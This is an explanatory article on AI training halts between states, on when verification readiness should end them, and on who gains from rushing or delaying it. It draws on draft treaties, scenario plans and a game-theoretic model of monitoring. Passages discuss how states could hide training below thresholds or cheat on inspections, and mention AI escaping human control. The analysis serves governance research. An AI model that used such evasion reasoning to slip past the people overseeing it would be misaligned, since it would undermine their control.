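# Incentives to Rush or Delay Verification When Its Completion Ends an AI Halt

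## What does it mean to end an AI halt when verification is ready?

An AI halt is an agreed or legally imposed stop to the training of AI systems above a set level. Researchers who fear that AI systems much more capable than people could escape human control have drafted several such halts, and each draft needs a condition for restarting training. One option is to tie the restart to verification, meaning the methods and institutions one party uses to check that another is following agreed rules on AI development. Training stops while governments build ways to check on each other, then resumes under rules once those checks work.

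Ending a halt when verification is ready gives the halt a purpose and an end point, but it also gives people reasons to rush or delay the work. Those who want to resume training gain from declaring verification ready too early, and those who want the halt to last gain if the work is never finished. Delay can also happen unintentionally, if the people with the power to finish the work have more urgent priorities. How much this matters depends on exactly what has to be ready and whether the halt really ends at that point, and existing proposals differ on both.

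### What a halt would stop and what it would leave alone

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and adjusts the weights slightly. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and it uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running a finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference and does not change the weights.

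Because training is arithmetic, the size of a training run can be measured by the total number of operations the chips perform. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is that the total is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴, operations.

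A halt can limit the total number of operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, contains a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The upper limit is low by current standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would prohibit training either of them again from scratch.

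Limiting operations is convenient because they leave physical traces. The chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain, and a frontier run needs thousands of them drawing power. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) outside monitored facilities; sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At that practical rate, sixteen of them would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, but 10²⁴ only after about four years. Lower-precision number formats would shorten those times, but a hidden cluster of this size still could not do frontier training, though it could reach the monitored band.

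The drawback is that the number of training operations is only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, as Scher and colleagues concede, and better algorithms and data make a model of any given size more capable every year. Their treaty therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.

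During a halt, people could still use existing AI models, and small-scale training would need no permission. A halt in this sense also differs from the pauses that companies sometimes impose on their own training, because other parties have a right to check that it is being followed.

### Checking the halt, checking the restart, judging safety

People use the word "verification" loosely. This causes serious problems when a halt is meant to end once verification is ready, because different kinds of checking become possible at very different times.

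Checking that a halt holds means finding out whether large-scale training is happening anywhere. Fairly simple methods can do much of this. Large training runs need chips that exchange data at very high speed, so an inspector who walks through a data centre and finds no high-speed cabling between the racks has learned most of what they need to know without seeing anything worth stealing. Undeclared data centres are harder to check, and for those Scher and colleagues rely on a combination of chip sales records, power consumption, intelligence work, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.

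Checking that resumed training follows the rules is a different job. Large runs are now legal and the cabling is back in place, so the inspector has to establish that the run she is checking is the authorised one, for example that it is no larger than declared and uses no forbidden method. To do that, she has to examine work that companies and states guard closely. Some designs put tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that a rival can confirm what a chip is doing without seeing everything it does. These mechanisms still need development, and Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors will at first need continuous physical access to the chips even to tell inference from training.

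Judging whether a model is safe is, strictly speaking, a separate task from verification. An inspector may know exactly how much computation, what data and what code went into training a model and still not know how it will behave. Developers don't write a model's weights by hand; the training process produces them. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can explain with certainty why an AI made a particular choice, or predict how it would act in situations unlike its training.

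If training is to resume under rules, there must first be a way to check that the resumed training follows them. Successfully verifying the halt shows only that the halt can be enforced, which is if anything a reason to keep it. But that success will come sooner and make a better headline, and a government in a hurry could easily present it as the verification everyone was waiting for.

Safety is a reason not to end a halt just because verification is ready. Verification is plausibly necessary for a restart under rules, since without it neither side could tell whether the other was following them. It is much less likely to be sufficient. The rules for resumed training could include safety tests, but checking compliance would then ensure safety only as far as the tests are reliable. If nobody has a test that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones, even perfect verification confirms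 only that developers have run an unreliable test.

### How ready is ready enough

No verification method catches every violation. How good a method is depends on two related quantities, the chance that it detects a violation and the time it takes to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing a forbidden training run in each month it is under way. The chance that they notice it within n months is then 1 − 0.8ⁿ. A three-month run has a 49 per cent chance of being discovered before it finishes, and a six-month run has a 74 per cent chance. If better methods raise the monthly chance to 50 per cent, the three-month run has an 88 per cent chance of being discovered, and the average wait for detection falls from five months to two.

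Discovering a violation after the training run has finished is too late to prevent anything, because the weights already exist and somebody can copy them. How quickly violations must be detected depends on what a cheat could gain in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is roughly right, the United States could lose its whole lead before a method that takes a year detected a violation, while a method that takes two months would leave some time to respond.

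Verification is ready when whoever decides judges it good enough for training to resume under rules. These numbers don't determine that point. Two honest people could disagree about whether 88 per cent is good enough, and dishonesty would make disagreement even more likely. The numbers can also only be estimates, because there is no track record of real violations of an AI treaty to calculate them from.

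Verification can also stop being adequate after it is ready. As algorithms improve, a violator needs fewer chips for the same result, so inspectors who could once be confident of spotting a forbidden training run have to look for a smaller one. If verification research is slow, it may fall behind these growing demands. Scher and colleagues also warn that some possible developments in AI would rule out robust monitoring altogether.

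### How three proposals end

The event, date or decision that ends a halt is its resumption trigger. Three recent proposals have quite different ones.

The closest proposal to a halt that ends when verification is ready is a two-stage deal, described in a September 2026 post on effective-altruist and AI-safety forums. Its author expects governments to act in a crisis, with a president and a handful of advisers making the main decisions in days, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. That would leave no time for a agreement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect. Instead, after two to four weeks of improvisation, the United States and China would strike an interim deal to last about three months. It might place strict requirements on data centres above a certain size to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems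 do the research that produces their more capable successors. Governments would check compliance using spies, satellites and inspectors, which they already trust. Meanwhile, they would spend heavily on better verification, which would support a durable deal that includes other countries. Superintelligence would come later still, if people wanted it and knew how to build it safely.

When verification is ready, the interim deal ends and a second, sturdier set of restrictions replaces it. Completing verification would therefore not lift all restrictions, although it would presumably determine how much training each side could do. Three months looks very short for getting the tools ready. By the author's count, fewer than 100 people worked full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI before any such crisis. The author assumes that this number would grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold once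 governments cared, which may be right about the money but is surely optimistic about how fast newcomers become useful. The timetable is rough, and it doesn't specify what would happen in the fourth month if the tools were not ready.

The proposal acknowledges the difficulty. A president would need to know, among other things, how to keep the resumption process from being "captured by whoever benefits from resuming, or from never resuming", and whether anyone can specify the durable deal in enough detail to know when they have reached it. The proposal does not answer either question.

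The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its plan, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, is to delay superintelligence to 2040. The plan is a scenario with dates, offered as a recommendation and not a forecast; Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and countries declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. Governments hold AI at about the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035, then impose a formal pause. In 2040 development continues to superintelligence. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

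Plan A contains two halts that end for different reasons. The first, which follows the 2029 agreement, ends when the parties have a system for monitoring each other's research, so its end depends largely on verification. The planners accept that if verification research goes more slowly than they hope, everything becomes riskier and more expensive, though they would still prefer the plan to the alternatives. The second, in 2035, is for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It is safer to read 2040 as the year by which the planners hope to finish that work than as a treaty deadline.

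They want an end in sight because treaties do not last forever, citing the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which broke down after about thirty years. A long halt also gives a secret project more time to succeed. If the race is going to restart anyway, they would rather it did so early and under good conditions.

Scher and colleagues, by contrast, propose a treaty that lasts until AI development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, which they think could take decades. The treaty needs working verification from the start, because no state would stop without assurance that its rivals had stopped too. Finishing the verification work would therefore not end the halt, but it would relax some restrictions. Finer control over what chips are doing would permit more use of them for safe purposes and require fewer inspections, so someone would still gain from faster progress.

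A treaty of this kind largely replaces the incentive to misjudge verification with an incentive to misjudge safety, which may be a bad trade. People can at least partly test whether inspectors would catch a hidden training run by hiding one and sending the inspectors to look. There is no comparable test for whether superintelligence would be safe. But a halt that ends on verification alone could end on time, with every rule followed, and leave the original danger in place. Which design is better depends a good deal on how long one thinks any deal between the United States and China would hold. A reader who expects it to last ten years should want it to achieve something in that time, and will lean towards Plan A. One who thinks it could last fifty has less reason to accept a restart before the safety question is answered.

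### No halt between governments yet

No international halt on frontier training is in force, and Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will for one did not exist. In the United States, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright, according to *AI 185: Preference Cascade*, a weekly AI news round-up.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which it said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that President Trump and President Xi would take the dialogue forward in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. According to his account of the agenda in The Straits Times' *US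 and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and had already agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

Nothing on that agenda limits training or would let one country check what the other trains. Shared testing methods concern how to judge safety, and an incident channel depends on each side choosing to report. Bessent also said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Straits Times expected the two presidents to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

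## Who gains if verification is finished sooner, and who gains if it is finished later?

No AI halt has yet taken effect, so any account of who would rush or delay the end of one rests mostly on inference. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects pressure in both directions. Companies with money at stake would work hard to satisfy whatever condition relaxes the restrictions, regardless of its purpose. Others might spend money to keep the restrictions even after safe development had become possible.

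Whether a party is ahead or behind in AI is an unreliable guide to whether it wants verification finished sooner or later, especially if the party is a state. A halt that binds everyone also stops those behind, so the leader has less reason to push for an early restart, and the others can't use a delay to catch up. The alternative to a longer halt is training under rules, which could suit a given party better or worse than an open race would.

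### Developers and chip makers

Each month of a halt costs a leading developer the extra income from the better models it would have trained. It can keep selling its existing models, but its investors have probably paid for better ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is preparing to sell shares to the public (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*), and people who buy shares in an AI company are mostly buying its future products. But the halt also saves the developer the cost of the next training run, and no competitor can overtake it by finishing one first.

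Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a coordinated slowdown, which would share this second advantage. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He hoped for perhaps an extra year or two, and said explicitly that he did not mean halting training. Two months later, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission, a claim that deserves some discount because he was describing his own company. Still, a leading developer can consistently want everyone to go more slowly and want any actual halt to end as soon as possible.

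The rules for the restart could change when a leading company wants verification finished. Plan A, for instance, would have frontier companies publish their algorithms when training resumes, so the company with the best model might prefer to sell it for another month before having to show rivals how it was made. A halt that preserves the ranking of companies also benefits whichever company is at the top, and critics of Amodei's proposal have a related suspicion. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries tend to acquire the regulation that governs them.

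Whether trailing developers gain from an earlier or later finish depends a lot on how much of their progress they owe to the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses "drafting", a term from cycling, for the advantage a company gets by staying close behind a faster one. One form is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Another is waiting a few months and buying the same training material at a fraction of the price. The article estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without drafting.

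ChinaTalk's point about drafting concerned a slowdown by the United States alone, but it also applies to a mutual halt. If the halt covers only the largest training runs, trailing developers can keep distilling the leaders' existing models in smaller runs and get closer every month, though the benefit shrinks as less is left to learn from those models. If the halt also covers their own best work, they are stuck selling a worse product and have no new American models to learn from. Trailing developers would want verification finished later in the first case and sooner in the second.

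How long a trailing company can wait also depends on how it is funded. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Some Chinese AI developers, such as Alibaba and Tencent, are large technology companies with other sources of income. A start-up that depends on investors' money is less able to withstand a long halt, even if the halt helps it technically.

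Chip makers' incentives are harder to judge, and are inferred here only from how they earn their money. They should favour an early restart, because a halt removes one of the main reasons for buying large numbers of advanced chips, although customers still need chips to run existing models. Verification would also place some burden on them. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes requiring the leading producers to hand over detailed records of what they make and sell, so that auditors could compare the totals with the chips that each side declares.

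Chip makers may also disagree among themselves. If training can resume only on chips with built-in tamper-resistant monitoring, the first company able to supply them can expect very large orders and will want the standard settled quickly. A competitor whose chips do not meet the standard would rather have another six months to redesign them. Chinese chip makers, which are behind American ones, might see a long halt as time to improve before the next rush of orders.

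### The leading state and the trailing state

American officials tend to say that any delay helps China. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", as 80,000 Hours reports. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge. Both remarks make sense as objections to stopping alone, but they are weaker against a mutual halt, since a rival that has also stopped training does not close the gap.

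The number of chips each side owns can change during a mutual halt. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. ChinaTalk cites a figure of about sixteen times for the top companies. Parrack adds that as AI improves, an advantage in computing power increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and manpower, because more chips can run more AI researchers and workers. If the ratio holds while training is stopped, the United States gives up little by waiting. If China's chip industry grows faster, or smugglers get enough chips past American export controls, each month of the halt makes the eventual restart less favourable to the United States, which then has a good reason to finish verification sooner.

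The value of a month also depends on what a state gains by being first. In an interview republished by Homeland Security Newswire as *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the economist Jason Furman doubts that the race has a finish line. He compares the best models to ever-faster cars, whose top speed matters to racing drivers but to few others. In AI, the best models matter for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research, while nearly everyone else can manage with something slower. If he is right, a month's delay harms the leading state less than its politicians suppose, and the trailing state gains less by catching up.

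The usual guess is that China would delay verification, and it has some reason to, since it could use the time to build chips, train engineers and absorb what American developers have already published or failed to protect. But Chinese commentators have complained that slowing down would fix the present order in place. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua on why American companies were calling for a slowdown. When staying ahead gets harder, he said, "you want everyone else to slow down". Ma was talking about companies, and doubted that any of them would slow down, so his remark doesn't show what the Chinese government would decide about a treaty. But a government that shared his view would think a halt kept it in second place, and would want verification finished quickly.

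A follower that gets much of its progress from the leader's new models has more reason to want verification finished sooner, because it gets no new models to learn from until the leader resumes training.

Whether the trailing state wants delay depends mainly on how much model development the halt fails to stop and which state is adding chips faster. If the halt stops model development on both sides and the chip ratio doesn't change, the trailing state gains nothing from a longer halt. It gains from delay if it can keep improving its models below the threshold or narrow the gap in chips.

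A government's fear of catastrophe can outweigh all of these incentives. The New Indian Express column describes a two-player race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. According to the column, that outcome disappears when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its supply of chips is cut. A government that seriously expects a restart to go wrong will accept many more months of halt, whether it is ahead or behind.

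A state may dislike the inspections whatever it thinks of the halt. Choussat and Khoja think this should be a small obstacle. They propose whole-lab inspection, in which Chinese and American inspectors work inside each other's AI companies and can read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They argue that foreign spies can already steal companies' trade secrets easily, so inspectors would add little to the leakage. They also think both states would want to look inside, because mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or a rogue AI would harm both of them wherever it started. A state that believed its secrets were well protected would expect inspectors to add more to the leakage, and might stall the inspection arrangements even though it wanted training to resume. An outsider would find it very hard to tell that state from one that was stalling to prolong the halt.

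### Halt advocates and inspectors

People who think further frontier training carries a serious risk of catastrophe gain from a later finish, because each month of the halt is a month without that risk. They gain whether or not verification is ready. Verification will probably mature before anyone knows how to make the models safe, which would make delay even more valuable to them.

The month also does harm, much of it to people who have no part in the argument. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An advocate who cares about what AI might do for medicine will want a shorter halt than one who doesn't. Good evidence that new models were safe would have the same effect. So would a fear that a halt without reliable checks might collapse, since the advocate would then need the verification work to keep the halt.

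A halt that ended when verification was ready would also give each side a reason to adopt the other's argument about feasibility. Today, people who oppose a slowdown tend to say that verification is years away, and people who favour one tend to say that simple methods would do. Choussat and Khoja take the second position, holding that human inspectors could already enforce quite detailed limits, including limits on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. During a halt, some opponents would start to argue that verification was nearly finished, and some supporters would start to point out complications. They need not be dishonest, because checking that training has stopped is easier than checking how it is being done. But an advocate who has argued that inspectors can enforce detailed limits now will have trouble explaining later why the restart must wait.

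Reasoning again from ordinary incentives, the verification body's staff also have a stake in when the work is finished. If the body exists only for the duration of the halt, finishing the work ends their jobs. But if resumed training needs inspectors at every large data centre for years, the body will grow much larger once the work is finished, so staff have a reason to hurry. Blame probably matters as much as employment. An official who approves a system that later misses a secret training run could be blamed for a disaster, while one who asks for three more months of testing risks some complaints, which encourages caution. An inspector who came from an AI company and hopes to return to one has more reason to finish sooner.

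### A simple illustration of when delay or haste pays

A small calculation shows how strong a deterrent would have to be. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary.

Suppose a party gains 2 from each extra month of halt. It can get that month by slow-walking, which means deliberately delaying the work while appearing to take part in it. There is a 25 per cent chance that the others catch it, and then it pays a penalty of 4. The expected penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1, which is less than 2, so the party delays. To stop it, the others must raise the penalty above 8 or the chance of catching it above 50 per cent. In general, delay pays when

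gain > chance of getting caught × penalty.

Suppose a party wants to resume and claims that verification is ready a month before it is. The certifying body (whoever decides on readiness) has a 30 per cent chance of accepting the claim, and the party gains 10 if it does, so the expected gain is 3 before any penalty. The claim fails 70 per cent of the time, so the penalty for a failed claim must exceed 3 ÷ 0.7, or about 4.3, to make the attempt unprofitable.

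These thresholds depend heavily on the probabilities assumed. If the others catch slow-walking only 5 per cent of the time, the penalty needed to deter it rises from 8 to 40. If a careless certifying body accepts 60 per cent of premature claims, the penalty for a failed one has to exceed 15; at 90 per cent it has to exceed 90. Slow-walking is probably harder to catch than a premature claim, because engineering projects often run late for honest reasons, whereas a failed claim leaves a test result that others can point to.

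Penalties of that size may not exist for the United States or China. Finke takes the pessimistic case, in which neither side can switch off the other's chips, and concludes that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If the worst available penalty is 4, the only way left to stop the slow-walker in this example is to catch it more than half the time.

The calculation treats the gain from a month of halt as fixed and positive. For several of the parties above, the gain could be positive or negative, and it may change sign during the halt. A trailing state gains from the halt while it is catching up, so it needs to be deterred from delaying verification, but it may not need deterring once it has nothing left to copy.

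### Gan's model of a halt that gets harder to keep

The invented numbers leave out time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, formally analyzes how long two rival states would willingly keep to a halt. Its central claim is that a halt becomes harder to sustain even when both sides comply and the visible gap between them stays the same.

The model has a leading state and a follower six months behind it. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering side of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the spread of knowledge from the leader, which is close to what ChinaTalk calls drafting:

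follower's progress per month = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month, about 10.6 per cent.

If the leader stops and the follower does not, the follower gains quickly at first because there is a lot to copy. As the gap closes, there is less to copy and it has to rely on its own slower research, so it needs longer to catch up than its six-month lag suggests. If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that is six months behind and needs twelve months to catch up must have a u of about 3.9, which means diffusion supplies about 80 per cent of its progress at that moment (81 per cent in the full model, in which research speeds up). Gan took both the six months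 and the twelve from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the model shows how the catch-up time could be double the lag but is not independent evidence that it is.

The danger in a mutual halt is that the follower, which has also agreed to stop, secretly continues. The leader then has a response window in which it must discover the secret programme and restart its own before the follower catches up. At the beginning of the halt, this window is twelve months minus the time the restart takes.

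The window shrinks because both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Four times the chips only double the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts a year into the halt has about twice the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, but faces the same frozen target, so it catches up in 8.61 months. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme would be in time to stop one that started on the first day, but not one that started a year later.

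The last step is to ask whether the states would pay for enough monitoring to keep each other honest. Gan gives each state 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other does not respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A state caught advancing ends up in the race, with 1.0. If monitoring produces findings at a rate of m per month, the chance of catching a cheat within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being attractive when

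e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0,

which works out as mw ≥ 0.383. Monitoring costs each state 27m, and no state will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Putting the two limits together, the states can sustain the agreement only while the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.89 months.

| Months into the halt | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
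|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response window (months) | 12.00 | 10.25 | 8.61 | 7.10 | 5.74 |
| Findings per month needed to deter cheating | 0.0319 | 0.0374 | 0.0445 | 0.0539 | 0.0667 |
| Value of the agreement to each state, after monitoring costs | 1.638 | 1.491 | 1.299 | 1.044 | 0.699 |
| Better than racing (1.0)? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and after that at least one state would rather race than pay for the monitoring. This happens earlier if the leader needs time to restart its programme: at month 14.8 if it needs one month, and at month 10.9 if it needs two.

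If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough, and cooperation lasts to month 31.8. The model stops there because Gan's halt is due to end at month 36 anyway, so a state that cheated later would not have time to catch up. Doubling the cost raises the required window to almost fourteen months, which the states never have, so they could not sustain the agreement even on the first day. Gan also tries an agreement that commits both states to the same amount of verified safety research. This lowers the risk of catastrophe when both comply, which makes complying more attractive, and cooperation lasts to month 25.5.

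In this model, when there is just enough monitoring to deter cheating by making it unprofitable, a state that cheats anyway still gets away with it about 68 per cent of the time.

### How far to trust the dates

The four payoffs are assumptions, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values of survival and strategic control behind them. The monitoring cost of 27 and the follower's twelve-month window if the leader cheats are assumptions too. If that second window also shrinks as chips accumulate, and a twelve-month head start is enough to be decisive, the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

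The catastrophe risks used in the payoffs are also chosen, and they are lower than those in Gan's simulation of the race. With the simulated risks, a race at the start of the halt is so dangerous that the leader would not restart after catching a cheat, so the threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes more believable as safety research slowly makes a race more survivable. Under these risks, the states can sustain an agreement only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

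The results also depend heavily on how much the follower relies on the leader. Cooperation lasts only to month 2.5 with a follower that is equally far behind and initially just as fast, but gets only 41 per cent of its progress from diffusion. A follower with as many chips as the leader, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement with it could start at the baseline monitoring cost. ChinaTalk's estimate that drafting roughly halves China's lag suggests that the dependence is real, but the estimate is not a measure of Gan's diffusion share.

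Even if a follower catches up with the leader, that may not matter. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but if the leader waits out the full 36 months and then restarts, it still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it to do lasting damage.

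The direction of the result is more robust than the dates. As long as both sides keep adding chips, a side that cheats later has more chips to use, and the leader has less time to react. A halt that also froze the stock of chips would remove this effect, but it would turn chip makers against the halt.

### What delay costs each state

The halt in Gan's model has a fixed length, so the model does not describe a state that delays verification to postpone the restart. It still gives some indication of what such a state would gain from the delay.

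Two years into a halt, the leading state's lead looks the same as on the first day, but the state has less than half as long to react if the follower cheats. This gives a cautious leader a reason other than commercial impatience to want verification finished. An official who reports only the gap between the best American and Chinese models would miss the change.

The trailing state has little to gain from delay unless it means to cheat. The same two years make cheating more promising for it, but it also pays for monitoring, and in the baseline case the agreement loses value equally for both sides. The loss is about 0.025 a month in the first six months and about 0.04 a month between months 12 and 18, by which time the agreement is worth barely more than a race. The temptation to cheat is greatest for a trailing state that expects to do badly in a race. If the leader expects 55 per cent of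 strategic control after a race instead of half, the trailing state gains less by cooperating, and the agreement lasts only to month 10.8.

Meanwhile, each extra month of a halt adds less safety than the last. In Gan's simulation, racing has an 80 per cent chance of leading to catastrophe. A mutual halt with continued safety research reduces that to 27 per cent if it lasts 12 months, 7 per cent if it lasts 24, and 2.3 per cent if it lasts 36. The first year removes about four percentage points of risk per month and the third year about 0.4. These figures assume that the first state to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from the other. If both programmes run to completion, even a 24-month halt leaves the risk at 79 per cent, and a longer halt is a poor substitute for making the follower's own models safer.

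Gan's calculation holds the cost of monitoring fixed, but better verification tools should reduce it. At half the monitoring cost, the states in the baseline example could have kept their agreement going for another year. Delaying verification work to prolong the halt could therefore end it early. If the tools arrive late, the states may abandon the halt in its second year, with verification still unfinished.

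## How could verification be declared ready too early?

If late verification could cause a halt to collapse, even people who support the halt have a reason to call the work finished early. Declaring verification ready before it meets the agreed standard is a premature readiness claim. Such a claim need not involve lying. One person might announce a date, another might shorten a test to meet it, and a committee might decide that a missing component doesn't matter much, each for a sensible reason.

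There has been no AI halt to study, so the nearest evidence comes from two stoppages in aerospace and from OpenAI's pauses of its own training in 2026. In all three cases, the people in charge had to decide whether something was safe to use again, not whether inspectors would catch a cheat. But a great deal of money or prestige depended on restarting, as it would for several of the parties to a halt.

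### How haste gets into the work

Announcing a restart date is probably the easiest way to create pressure to declare verification ready. A developer that tells investors it will resume training in March has to explain itself if it doesn't, and can then blame whoever is still running tests. Suppliers and customers also plan around the date, so a delay would annoy more people. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal for developers to stop together when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, repeats earlier advice that developers should avoid promising release dates.

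Once the completion date is public, cutting tests is a tempting way to meet it. Suppose that inspectors plan 60 trials in which they search for a training run that a team has hidden. If they find all 60 runs, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that they would miss fewer than about 5 per cent of such runs. (With n trials and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).) If they have time for only ten trials and find all ten runs, the limit rises to 26 per cent, but a minister can still announce that the inspectors found every hidden run.

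Leaving out the difficult trials does more damage than leaving out trials at random. If the teams hide runs only in declared data centres, nobody learns whether the inspectors could find an undeclared data centre. Tests based on past failures have a milder form of this problem. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after incidents with it, then wrote new tests based on the failures it had observed. Such tests are realistic, but safeguards can pass all of them and still fail in a new way.

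Alaga and Schuett also warn that developers who test their own models can, intentionally or not, run the tests in a way that keeps the results below the danger threshold. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Verification teams could similarly skew their results by practising on the kind of hidden run they expect in the trial.

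Everyone could also agree to treat an unmet requirement as met in substance. Suppose the agreed standard calls for tamper-resistant monitoring on all of a million chips, and engineers have fitted it to 90 per cent of them. The remaining 100,000 chips are more than enough for frontier training, and a state that wanted to cheat would use those, even though negotiators could reasonably say that the work is nearly done. Generous readings are less risky when the failures are accidents, because nobody is deliberately exploiting the gap. Still, some requirements turn out to be pointless or impossible, and insisting on them would prolong the halt for nothing.

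The choice of assessor matters for much the same reason as the choice of test. Suppose that each of five assessors has an independent 20 per cent chance of approving an inadequate system. A party that must accept one assessor's opinion has a 20 per cent chance of getting such a system approved. If it can consult all five and publish only the most favourable opinion, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. This requires no bribery, and the assessor who signs may believe that the system works.

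Managers can cite the cost of idle data centres whenever they discuss the restart. A developer with 100,000 training chips that it could rent out at $2 an hour each forgoes $4.8 million a day while they sit idle. This cost is real, but it has no bearing on whether verification works. It may also be exaggerated, because many of the chips could run existing models for customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI was so short of computing power that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro tier. A company in that position could presumably put much of its training capacity to other uses quickly. Alaga and Schuett mention planning such uses in advance. This would work less well under a general halt, since every developer would have spare chips at once and the price of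 using them would fall.

### Boeing's return dates for the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019, and US airlines could fly it again only after the FAA accepted Boeing's changes.

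Boeing announced in May 2019 that it had finished the new software. In June, FAA test pilots using a simulator found another fault, this time in how the aircraft behaved if a flight-control computer failed, and Boeing had to revise the software again. A regulator that had taken the May announcement as proof of readiness would have missed the fault.

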